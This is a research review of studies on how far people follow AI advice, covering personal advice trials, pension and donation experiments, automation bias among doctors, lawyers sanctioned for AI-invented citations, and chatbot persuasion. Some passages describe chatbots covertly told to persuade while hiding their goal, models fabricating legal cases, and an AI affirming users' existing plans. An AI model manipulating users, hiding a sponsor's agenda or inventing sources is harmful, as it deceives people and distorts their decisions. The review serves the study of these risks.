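The participants in the Oxford trial were deciding about invented illnesses, so their choices are weak evidence of how often people act on advice about their own lives. Researchers who studied real problems and real money got results that seem to conflict. In a UK trial, three quarters of people reported following a chatbot's personal advice. In a later experiment, people who discussed a charitable gift with a chatbot gave about as much as people who didn't discuss it with anyone. Differences in how the researchers measured following, and in what the chatbots advised, explain much of the apparent conflict.

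### Measures of following

Researchers mostly use five measures, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | What researchers record | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | What people plan to do, or think they would do | Whether they do it |
| Self-report at follow-up | What people say they did, days or weeks later | Faulty memory, a wish to please, and how much of the advice people carried out |
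| Weight of advice | How far a person's answer moves towards the adviser's | Decisions that have no number attached, and anything the person does afterwards |
| Choices with real money | What people choose when it affects a payment | How they would choose with much more at stake |
| Usage logs | What people type, and whether they come back | Whatever happens after they close the window |

The easiest measure to collect is what people say they would do. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people which of three AI advisers, if any, they would use for some new tasks. Participants rejected all three 12% of the time when the adviser would only give advice, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. People seem more willing to use a system that only answers than one that acts, but the choices were hypothetical.

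Chat logs sometimes show behaviour that people don't report. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a Google DeepMind chatbot on five consecutive days. People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations did not report opening up more than the others, but the number of personal details in their messages rose faster. The logs don't show whether anyone went on to have the difficult conversation that the chatbot recommended.

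Weight of advice is the most precise of the five. The formula is

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Somebody who first guesses 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 50 gives the advice a weight of (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

The same average weight can come from very different behaviour. If everybody in a group moves halfway towards the advice, the average is 0.5, but it is also 0.5 if half of them copy the advice and the rest keep their original answers. When the advice is badly wrong, the people who copy it take on the whole error.

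The formula also gives no result when the adviser agrees with the person's first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. A person might hesitate over a plan, then go ahead because a chatbot approved of it. Researchers who check only whether the person's answer changed will count this as no effect, while those who ask the person later will probably count it as following the advice.

### The UK trial

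The fullest evidence on personal advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered some questions about it, and then talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

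The researchers randomly assigned people to nine conditions. In eight, the model discussed the participant's problem, and its instructions varied in three ways: whether they stressed safety, whether they called for specific actions or general advice, and whether they included personal information about the participant. In the ninth, the control, people talked about their hobbies or interests. Everyone knew they were talking to a language model and had been told to treat its advice with caution.

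Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants came back for a second session. Of those in the eight advice conditions, 75.6% reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies.

The control group's figure is surprisingly high. GPT-4o gave suggestions in the hobby conversations too, about 0.4 per exchange, and most people reported acting on them. The gap of 16 percentage points is therefore a difference in how often people followed two kinds of advice. It does not measure how many people did something they would not otherwise have done, because the trial had no group that discussed the same problems without getting advice. Somebody who was already planning to see a doctor could get that advice from the model, go, and truthfully report following it.

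People were more likely to follow advice that they had found surprising. This is some evidence that the model did more than endorse existing plans, since people are unlikely to have been planning something that surprised them. But it is a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly vary how surprising the advice was.

Luettgau and colleagues warn that participants may have misremembered what they did or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A yes also doesn't show how much someone did. Participants were more likely to report following advice when the conversation had a higher density of it, as we would expect if people answer yes after acting on any one of several suggestions. The intentions people reported right after the conversation strongly predicted their later answers, but someone who likes to seem cooperative could say yes both times.

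Luettgau and colleagues were most worried by their finding that people did not become more selective as the stakes rose. They had a language model grade how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the main piece of advice in each conversation was. People reported following more than 60% of the advice with high or very high stakes, and the stakes had no statistically significant effect. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice. Experience didn't seem to make people warier either, since more frequent chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice.

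This is a good reason not to rely on users to screen out risky advice, but it doesn't show that they follow a chatbot blindly when a lot is at stake. Most participants brought fairly low-stakes problems. Those who discussed a big decision may already have been close to making it, in which case they needed less persuading.

Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over the control, in which people discussed a hobby. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported feeling better than people who didn't, but the same was true of those who followed suggestions about their hobbies. People who are ready to change their lives may both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is.

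Few of the replies were potentially harmful. A smaller language model checked every reply before the participant saw it, and the system replaced any it flagged. The researchers had trained this filter on several thousand examples of advice that clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors had graded for harm. They later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged 0.09% of all GPT-4o's messages to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people, or 0.96% of participants, would have seen at least one such message. Telling GPT-4o to put safety first made no detectable difference to the rate.

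The true rate could be higher, because this count includes only what the filter caught. In testing, the filter classified 96% of examples correctly, but those examples came from the clearly safe and clearly harmful ends of a five-point scale. The experts also often disagreed about how harmful a piece of advice was. Because the filter blocked harmful replies before people saw them, the trial can't show whether people would have followed bad advice as readily as they followed the rest.

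### When the system knows the user

Of the three instructions, only the one about personal information reliably changed how often people followed the advice. With it, 77.7% of people said they had followed the advice, compared with 73.6% without it. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger in ordinary use, where an assistant may remember hundreds of earlier conversations.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) found a much larger effect in a narrower task. The researchers asked 240 people to rank three drug-company stocks, chosen for their similar prospects, then discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had decided on beforehand. With the same recommendation and evidence, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking when the AI framed its case around their circumstances and values, compared with 35.0% when it did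 not. Matching the AI's tone to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings.

People who received the tailored arguments reported feeling more influenced than the others did, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or intelligent. A company that tracked only satisfaction and trust would have missed the change in their decisions.

In the DeepMind trial, by contrast, people who used either of two personalised versions of the chatbot reported after the first session that they were less inclined to take its advice than people who used the ordinary version, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people find a chatbot presumptuous when it seems to know too much about them too soon. But one of the two versions relied on memories of earlier conversations and had none on the first day, so its instructions may explain the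 difference better than any information it had about users. Uptake then rose over the five days in every group, which suggests that familiarity matters at least as much as personalisation.

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether people would accept impossible suggestions for using a household object. Those who had spent five days with a personalised chatbot accepted no more of these suggestions than the others. The group that used the version with memory may have accepted more of the plausible suggestions, which would mean they were slightly better at telling good advice from bad.

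The three experiments differ too much to give a single estimate of the effect of personalisation. Using a person's circumstances to make a better argument seems to change their decisions, at least when they have little reason to prefer one option. There is less evidence that people become more likely to follow a chatbot's advice in general because it knows about them.

### Pensions: people move about halfway

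*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with pension savers that did not rely on participants' memory, because it recorded each choice before and after the advice. In the experiment, 400 South Korean employees divided an imaginary pension pot among eleven investment products. Each of them then saw an AI's recommended portfolio next to their own and could make changes. A computer simulated how the final portfolio would perform, and the participant received a real bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly 20 US dollars) based on the result.

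After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and 95% of those who did moved towards it.

To measure how far people moved towards the advice, the researchers needed a version of weight of advice that works for eleven numbers at once. Suppose a saver starts with everything in cash, and the AI recommends half cash and half bonds. The saver ends up with 70% in cash, 10% in bonds and 20% in shares. In the order cash, bonds, shares, the recommended change was (−50, 50, 0) and the actual change was (−30, 10, 20). Multiplying the two changes for each asset and adding the results gives 2,000. Dividing this by the sum of the squares of the recommended change, 5,000, gives a weight of 0.4, which means the saver went 40% of the way towards the advice. The rest of the change was the saver's own idea.

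On this measure the average weight was 0.51 among those who revised, and 0.41 if we count the others as zero.

Some people would have changed their minds on a second look without any advice. The researchers could allow for this because they randomly gave each participant one of two recommendations, which two OpenAI models had produced from the same table of products. GPT-4 Turbo recommended putting 30% of the money into one of the two riskiest products and 60% into high-risk products overall. GPT-4o recommended putting only 20% into high-risk products and spreading the money more widely. Participants knew that the advice came from an AI but not which one.

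The riskier recommendation put 40 percentage points more in high-risk products than the cautious one did, and people who saw it ended up with about 14 points more in those products than people who saw the cautious one. Across the whole portfolio, people's choices differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did. Neither group got a detectably better return for the risk it took. A short written rationale had no clear effect on how closely people followed the advice.

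The model a person asks can therefore change how much risk they take, even if they only partly follow its advice. A single model can also give different answers to the same question. The researchers queried each model 100 times and used its most common portfolio, which GPT-4o produced only 16 times. This variation should make savers' mistakes slightly less correlated than if everyone received the same portfolio.

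Overconfidence may explain why some people moved less. After the task, 27% believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, though only 3% had such a portfolio. Savers who wrongly believed this closed about 14% of the distance to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. But the savers gave their opinion after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice.

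### Donations: better ratings, similar gifts

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered about 420 people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money. Some people first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone.

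People rated the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, in each case by at least 0.9 standard deviations, which is a very large gap for this kind of experiment. They also reported that the AI had changed their minds slightly more.

The average gift was £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no adviser. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the published test implies a 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect that runs from about £10 less to £1 more than with no adviser, so the experiment can't rule out that talking to the AI reduced the average gift by about a third.

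The AI affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, however, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.7, almost exactly what the human advisers suggested.

### What could reconcile the results

The donors may have been just as willing to take advice as the pension savers, who gave it an average weight of 0.41. The AI named an amount in about 64% of conversations, and its average suggestion was £6.3 higher than the average gift without an adviser. If the donors had given its suggestions the same weight as the savers did, the average gift would have risen by 0.64 × 0.41 × £6.3, or about £1.65, which is too small a change for an experiment of this size to detect. The calculation is rough, because the people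 who received a suggestion may have differed from those who didn't, but it shows how little the AI advised most donors to change their gifts.

The savers, by contrast, received recommendations that were often far from their own portfolios, and Choi and colleagues designed the experiment so that half of them saw a very different portfolio from the other half. Maier and colleagues let the AI talk freely, which is closer to how people use a chatbot, but this meant that donors received different advice. If the AI encouraged some donors to give more and others to give less, the changes would partly cancel out in the average.

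The results of the donation experiment and the UK trial differ as much as they do partly because the studies used different measures. If Maier and colleagues had asked people two weeks later whether they had followed the AI's advice, many would probably have said yes, because the AI had approved of what they already planned to do. The UK researchers might have found a much smaller effect if they had recorded people's plans before the conversation and compared them with what people later did.

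People's prior intentions probably matter too. The amount donors said they would give before the conversation strongly predicted what they gave after it. Most people have some idea of how generous they want to be, and an AI has no special expertise on that. Most have weaker opinions about how to divide money among eleven unfamiliar products, and could reasonably think that a machine knows more.

The stakes explain less than one might expect about whether people follow AI advice. Both money experiments involved small sums, yet the advice changed the savers' choices but not, on average, the donors'. In the UK trial, which involved real problems, people followed high-stakes advice about as often as lower-stakes advice. None of the three studies tested what people do when a mistake could cost them their savings.

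### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Before chatbots, psychologists disagreed about whether people trust machines too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people lose confidence in a statistical algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Many chose the human even after seeing the algorithm do better. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. People can always adjust the advice they get from an answer-only system, and the pension savers did so freely.

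*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The tasks included estimating a number from a picture and forecasting how popular songs would be. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among experienced forecasters, whose accuracy suffered because they relied on the algorithm less.

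These findings are more compatible than their names suggest. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), which combines the results of 163 studies, concludes that people prefer AI to humans only when they think it is more capable and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment. In those cases they prefer AI by a modest 0.27 standard deviations, while in all others they prefer humans by 0.50. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and resist it for tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

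People in the UK trial readily followed AI advice on their health, careers and relationships. This doesn't necessarily contradict the older studies, because most of those asked whether people would rather have a human or a machine, and the UK participants had only the machine. A person can prefer to see a counsellor and still act on a chatbot's suggestion when no counsellor is available. Chatbots also respond to the details of each person's situation, so people have less reason to think that a machine treats everybody alike.

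People tend to favour AI more when rating advice than when acting on it. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people rate AI and human advice about equally when they are only judging it, but prefer human advice when they have to decide whether to accept it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* also reports that appreciation is stronger for attitudes than for behaviour. The donors fit this pattern, as they praised the AI but did not give more because of it. The people ranking stocks in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues did the opposite, changing their decisions without thinking any better of the AI. People's stated trust in a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how much they follow its advice.

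Aversion may also be weaker with chatbots because it depends on people seeing the machine make mistakes. A forecaster finds out within days or months whether a prediction was right. But someone who turns down a job on a chatbot's advice may never find out whether that was a mistake, and so has no reason to trust the next answer less.

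## Why people accept wrong advice from machines

Undiscovered mistakes are one source of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment or other evidence. The bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong suggestion, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because a program recommended it. An error of omission is missing something the machine didn't flag, as when a doctor overlooks an allergy because the program gave no warning.

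*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* uses a stricter definition, counting an error of commission only if the clinician already had information that contradicted the advice. Someone who knew nothing about the subject and believed a wrong answer would be misinformed, but would not meet this definition because they had no better judgment to override.

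### Cockpits and clinics

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied both errors in the 1990s, when airline pilots were handing more of their work to computers. In an experiment they published with Mark Burdick in 1999, students monitored a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The students without the aid did better. The students with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its recommendations even when other instruments, which were always accurate, contradicted them.

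In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed the bias to people's limited attention. When a machine seems to be handling a task, people turn their attention elsewhere, especially when they are busy. A 2012 review found similar errors among clinicians who used computerised decision aids.

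### Which cases to count

There are four possible outcomes when a person receives advice.

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Useful reliance | Underreliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Error caught |

You can see overreliance only in the bottom row, where the machine's advice is wrong. Right advice usually outnumbers wrong advice, so a measure that combines the rows mostly reflects what people do when the machine is right.

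Suppose two doctors each receive 1,000 recommendations, 950 of them right and 50 wrong. For simplicity, assume that a doctor who rejects right advice always makes the wrong decision, and that a doctor who rejects wrong advice always makes the right one.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 931 of 950 | 48 of 50 | 933 of 1,000 |
| Doctor B | 874 of 950 | 10 of 50 | 914 of 1,000 |

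Doctor A is more accurate overall, at 93.3%, but accepts 96% of the AI's wrong recommendations. If every mistake is equally serious, Doctor A is the better choice. But if accepting those recommendations would send cancer patients home, while Doctor B's needless rejections mostly lead to an extra test, patients are safer with Doctor B.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) shows how much an error rate depends on which cases are counted. Medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, they gave up a correct judgment because of wrong advice from the AI, which the paper reports as an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the 560 include assessments where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, and this error could not happen in those, so the rate among the rest must be higher. The AI's advice corrected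 a wrong judgment only 29 times, so on this question it did slightly more harm than good.

The clearest test of whether people accept wrong advice uses cases where they had the right answer before they saw the advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports such cases among 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. The doctors answered multiple-choice questions alone, saw the answer and sources offered by an AI system called CORA, and could then change their answers. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

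That is a large improvement. But in the 48 decisions where the doctor started out right and CORA was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer 17 times (35%).

### When checking doesn't seem worth it

Much of this behaviour makes sense if we consider what checking costs. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *q* the probability that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss that catching it would prevent, and *c* the cost of the check. On average, checking pays if

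*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes five minutes and finds half of all errors, and an error that is missed takes 200 minutes to fix later. If 6% of answers are wrong, each check saves an average of 0.06 × 0.5 × 200 = 6 minutes of fixing, which is more than the five minutes it takes. The user therefore checks every answer, but 3% of the answers they use are still wrong.

Suppose the developer then improves the model so that only 4% of its answers are wrong. Checking an answer now saves four minutes on average but takes five, so the user stops checking. The user then accepts wrong answers 4% of the time, up from 3% with the old model. The error rate would have to fall below 3% for the user to make fewer mistakes than before.

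The user still saves time by not checking. Checking and repairs used to take an average of 11 minutes per answer, and repairs alone now take 8. Skipping checks becomes a problem when someone else bears the loss. A tired doctor who skips a check saves five minutes, but the patient suffers most of the consequences of an error, so a doctor who weighs only their own interests may check far too little.

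People seem to check a machine's advice less when checking takes more effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking unusually easy. They asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page, and 64% opened both every time. In earlier studies, where people had to follow links to other websites, only 10–28% did so.

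The task probably encouraged checking too, since participants had to choose between using the AI's verdict and calling for more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could tell right verdicts from wrong ones to a fair extent, but they still used 36% of the wrong ones, compared with 73% of the right ones.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, reports that participants agreed with the AI in 50% of decisions when they used the documents and 64% when they didn't. This fits the idea that evidence helps people resist bad advice, but participants chose whether to use the documents. Those who trusted the AI less also relied on the documents more, so their distrust could explain part of the gap.

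### Signs of quality that mislead

Someone who doesn't check an answer has to judge it by how it looks. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, people used 63% of the verdicts that came with a high certainty score and 47% of those with a low one. The researchers had chosen the claims so that certainty was unrelated to whether the verdict was right. Participants could not have known this, and following the score would be sensible with a system whose confidence matched its accuracy.

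Fluent prose may have a similar effect, because people who write fluently about a subject often know it well. A language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluency itself causes overreliance but found no study that had tested this directly.

People who doubt their own ability are also more likely to rely on a machine. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 American adults to plan four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party, and offered a $10 prize for the most complete plan for each. Participants could ask for a plan that GPT-4 had written, and did so for 81% of the events. Those who were less confident about planning an event asked more often and stayed closer to the AI's plan,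 though the second effect was small.

Many people who asked for advice seem to have copied the AI's plan with few changes. On a 0-to-1 scale of textual similarity to the AI's plan, 53% of their plans scored above 0.8, compared with 5% of plans written without advice.

The researchers had secretly deleted an important step from each AI plan, which makes this a rare test of errors of omission with a chatbot. The deleted step appeared in 30% of the plans that people wrote without advice and 15% of those they wrote with it. People who ask for help may take less care, so Colombatto and colleagues ran a second experiment and assigned the advice at random. They deleted three steps from each plan, and the 300 participants included 25% of the deleted steps without advice and 18% with it.

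People who had advice still made more complete plans overall, covering 56% of the steps in a model answer compared with 44% for people without it. Copying was therefore reasonable for most purposes. But the advice seems to have stopped some people from thinking of steps they would have remembered by themselves. Looking for false statements would not have helped them, because the AI's plan could leave out steps without saying anything false.

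Advice can also make people less willing to leave a question unanswered. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants earned money for accuracy.

Experts under time pressure may accept bad suggestions no more often, but make less effort to correct them. This effect is less obvious than the older research on attention might suggest. In the tumour experiment, hurried experts still wrongly abandoned their own judgments about 7% of the time, but their estimates in those cases were further from the truth.

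### How good advice hides the bad

A long run of right answers gives people a good reason to trust a machine, and the same trust makes its next error harder to catch. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

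| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment can't show how much the opening run of right answers contributed to the errors, because all the radiologists saw it. It is also weak evidence of how often such errors happen in hospitals, where the software might be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

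Users can also overestimate a system's reliability by judging it on easy questions. Someone who has asked a chatbot a hundred ordinary questions about grammar and cooking, and never noticed a mistake, may put its error rate at about 1%. That estimate is reasonable for similar questions, but the chance of a wrong answer could be much higher when the same person asks how two medicines interact.

The errors that remain in a good system are also the ones that look most like right answers, because developers and users find the obvious errors first. For example, doctors had good reason to pay attention to the sources that CORA displayed. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found no support.

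But that clue also made the remaining errors more convincing. Among doctors who began with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from CORA, 23 of 25 (92%) kept their own answer when they thought none of the sources supported CORA. Only 8 of 23 (35%) did when they thought a source supported it. These numbers are small, but a difference this large is hard to explain by chance. The doctors judged the sources themselves, though, so some may have found support in a source because the answer had already persuaded them.

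### Doctors who receive deliberate errors

Training doctors to be critical of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

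Doctors who received the flawed set scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the errors didn't affect those cases, the whole gap of 14.4 points in first-choice diagnoses came from the other three, where it would have been about 29 points. The doctors who saw the errors would then have got roughly 62% of the cases with errors right. They caught or ignored many of the errors, but the errors still made their diagnoses much less accurate.

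The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell from it whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. In a simulated diagnostic study described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice reduced the accuracy of 223 health professionals below their unaided level. Being able to ignore bad advice therefore doesn't ensure that doctors do as well as they would without it.

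### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers have a duty to check the authorities they cite, and checking that a case exists usually takes only a few minutes, yet some still cite cases that a chatbot has made up. The first famous example was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Courts around the world have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The count comes from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris.

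The legal technology company Vaquill reported that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 the previous December, so the total roughly tripled in under ten months.

Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a precedent. The number involving American lawyers is growing quickly too. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* counts 14 such decisions in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October.

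Courts usually fine lawyers who file false AI citations or order them to pay the other side's costs, and some courts also reprimand lawyers, remove them from the case or refer them to a disciplinary body. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a third lawyer, who had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for it, was not fined. In a more severe case, a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. An expert told Law Times that the highest figure in Canada is $31,150 in costs (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026).

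These sums would easily justify a few minutes of checking if lawyers expected to need it. Most likely, they put the chance of an invented case close to zero, so even a large penalty hardly affects their decision about whether to check. Checking 30 citations also takes an hour or more and will probably find nothing. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society looked at 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly came from solo practices or small firms. These lawyers may have less time and fewer colleagues to read a draft, or large firms may make the same mistakes but catch them before filing.

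Some lawyers may not have set out to consult an AI. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor in England had cited a precedent that did not exist. The newspaper understood that it came from an AI response during an internet search. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" (Guardian report, quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*).

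These errors can also harm clients. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a filing that contained invented police testimony. The court fined the lawyer, whose client was appealing a murder conviction.

None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI and check properly. They also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. Anyone can search for a case to see whether it exists, but they have to read it to see whether it supports the argument. Legal research tools that retrieve real documents reduce invented cases more than they reduce misused ones. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17–33% for such tools. Newer versions may do better, but lawyers who trust them because the cases are real could still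 miss errors in the argument.

### People reject good advice too

In several trials, doctors with a good model have done worse than the model alone, so they were not simply deferring to it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave GPT-4 to half of a group of 50 American doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

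The doctors therefore left a lot of good advice unused, though not necessarily by rejecting it. Some may have asked the model narrow questions or left out details, as members of the public did in the Oxford trial. In a 2026 trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI did improve doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with it were not reliably better than the AI alone.

Some evidence from ordinary practice is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' information before they saw a specialist. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had this help from those of doctors who didn't, so there was no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers did not plant any errors, and if the assessments were mostly right, doctors who copied them would often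 have written much the same notes as doctors who reasoned independently.

In the CORA study, doctors who were wrong at first rejected CORA's correct answer in 61 of 171 decisions (about 36%), and doctors who were right at first accepted a wrong answer in 17 of 48 (about 35%). Because good advice was much more common, the doctors lost over three times as many right answers by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice. Remedies such as forced pauses, explanations and stated uncertainty therefore have to make people better at telling good advice from bad. A warning that only made these doctors more suspicious of all advice could easily have lowered their accuracy.

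## How conversation with AI changes beliefs and judgment

The doctors and lawyers in those studies mostly received an answer and then used or ignored it. In a conversation, a person can object and the system can reply, which gives it more chances to change the person's mind. In experiments since 2024, a chat of about ten minutes typically moved political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, though much of the change faded within weeks.

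### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Someone who informs you gives you facts relevant to your question, whatever conclusion they support, while someone who persuades you has already decided what they want you to believe or do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion openly offers evidence and lets people weigh it, while manipulation bypasses their reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasizes awareness more, describing manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding.

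Suppose a construction company secretly instructs a chatbot to win support for a bypass. When a resident asks whether the town should build it, the chatbot gives twenty accurate facts, all in favour. The resident expects a balanced answer, so they give the list more weight than they would if they read it in a company leaflet. Although the resident could check every fact, as in rational persuasion, this seems to be manipulation because hiding the company's role makes the list more persuasive. It would be ordinary advocacy if the chatbot had first disclosed who was paying for its advice.

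One experiment came close to testing this difference. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people in the UK talked to a chatbot that was instructed to argue for a set position and hide its goal. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 people in all, in which a general warning also reduced persuasion.

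Whether people know they are talking to a machine seems to matter less. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that an AI's arguments also reduced conspiracy beliefs in people who thought the arguments came from a human.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In most of these experiments, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to an AI about it, and rate it again. A control group talks to an AI about something neutral, because answers can change even without any persuasion. If both groups start at an average of 45, and the first group ends at 56 and the control group at 47, the effect is 9 percentage points.

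This doesn't mean that 9 people in 100 changed sides, because the same average can come from very different individual changes, as with weight of advice. To measure persistence, researchers ask the same people again weeks or months later and calculate how much of the original effect is left.

### Politics and elections

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Persuasive conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points on average. People could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven, which took about nine minutes.

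Conversation itself made a difference. A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

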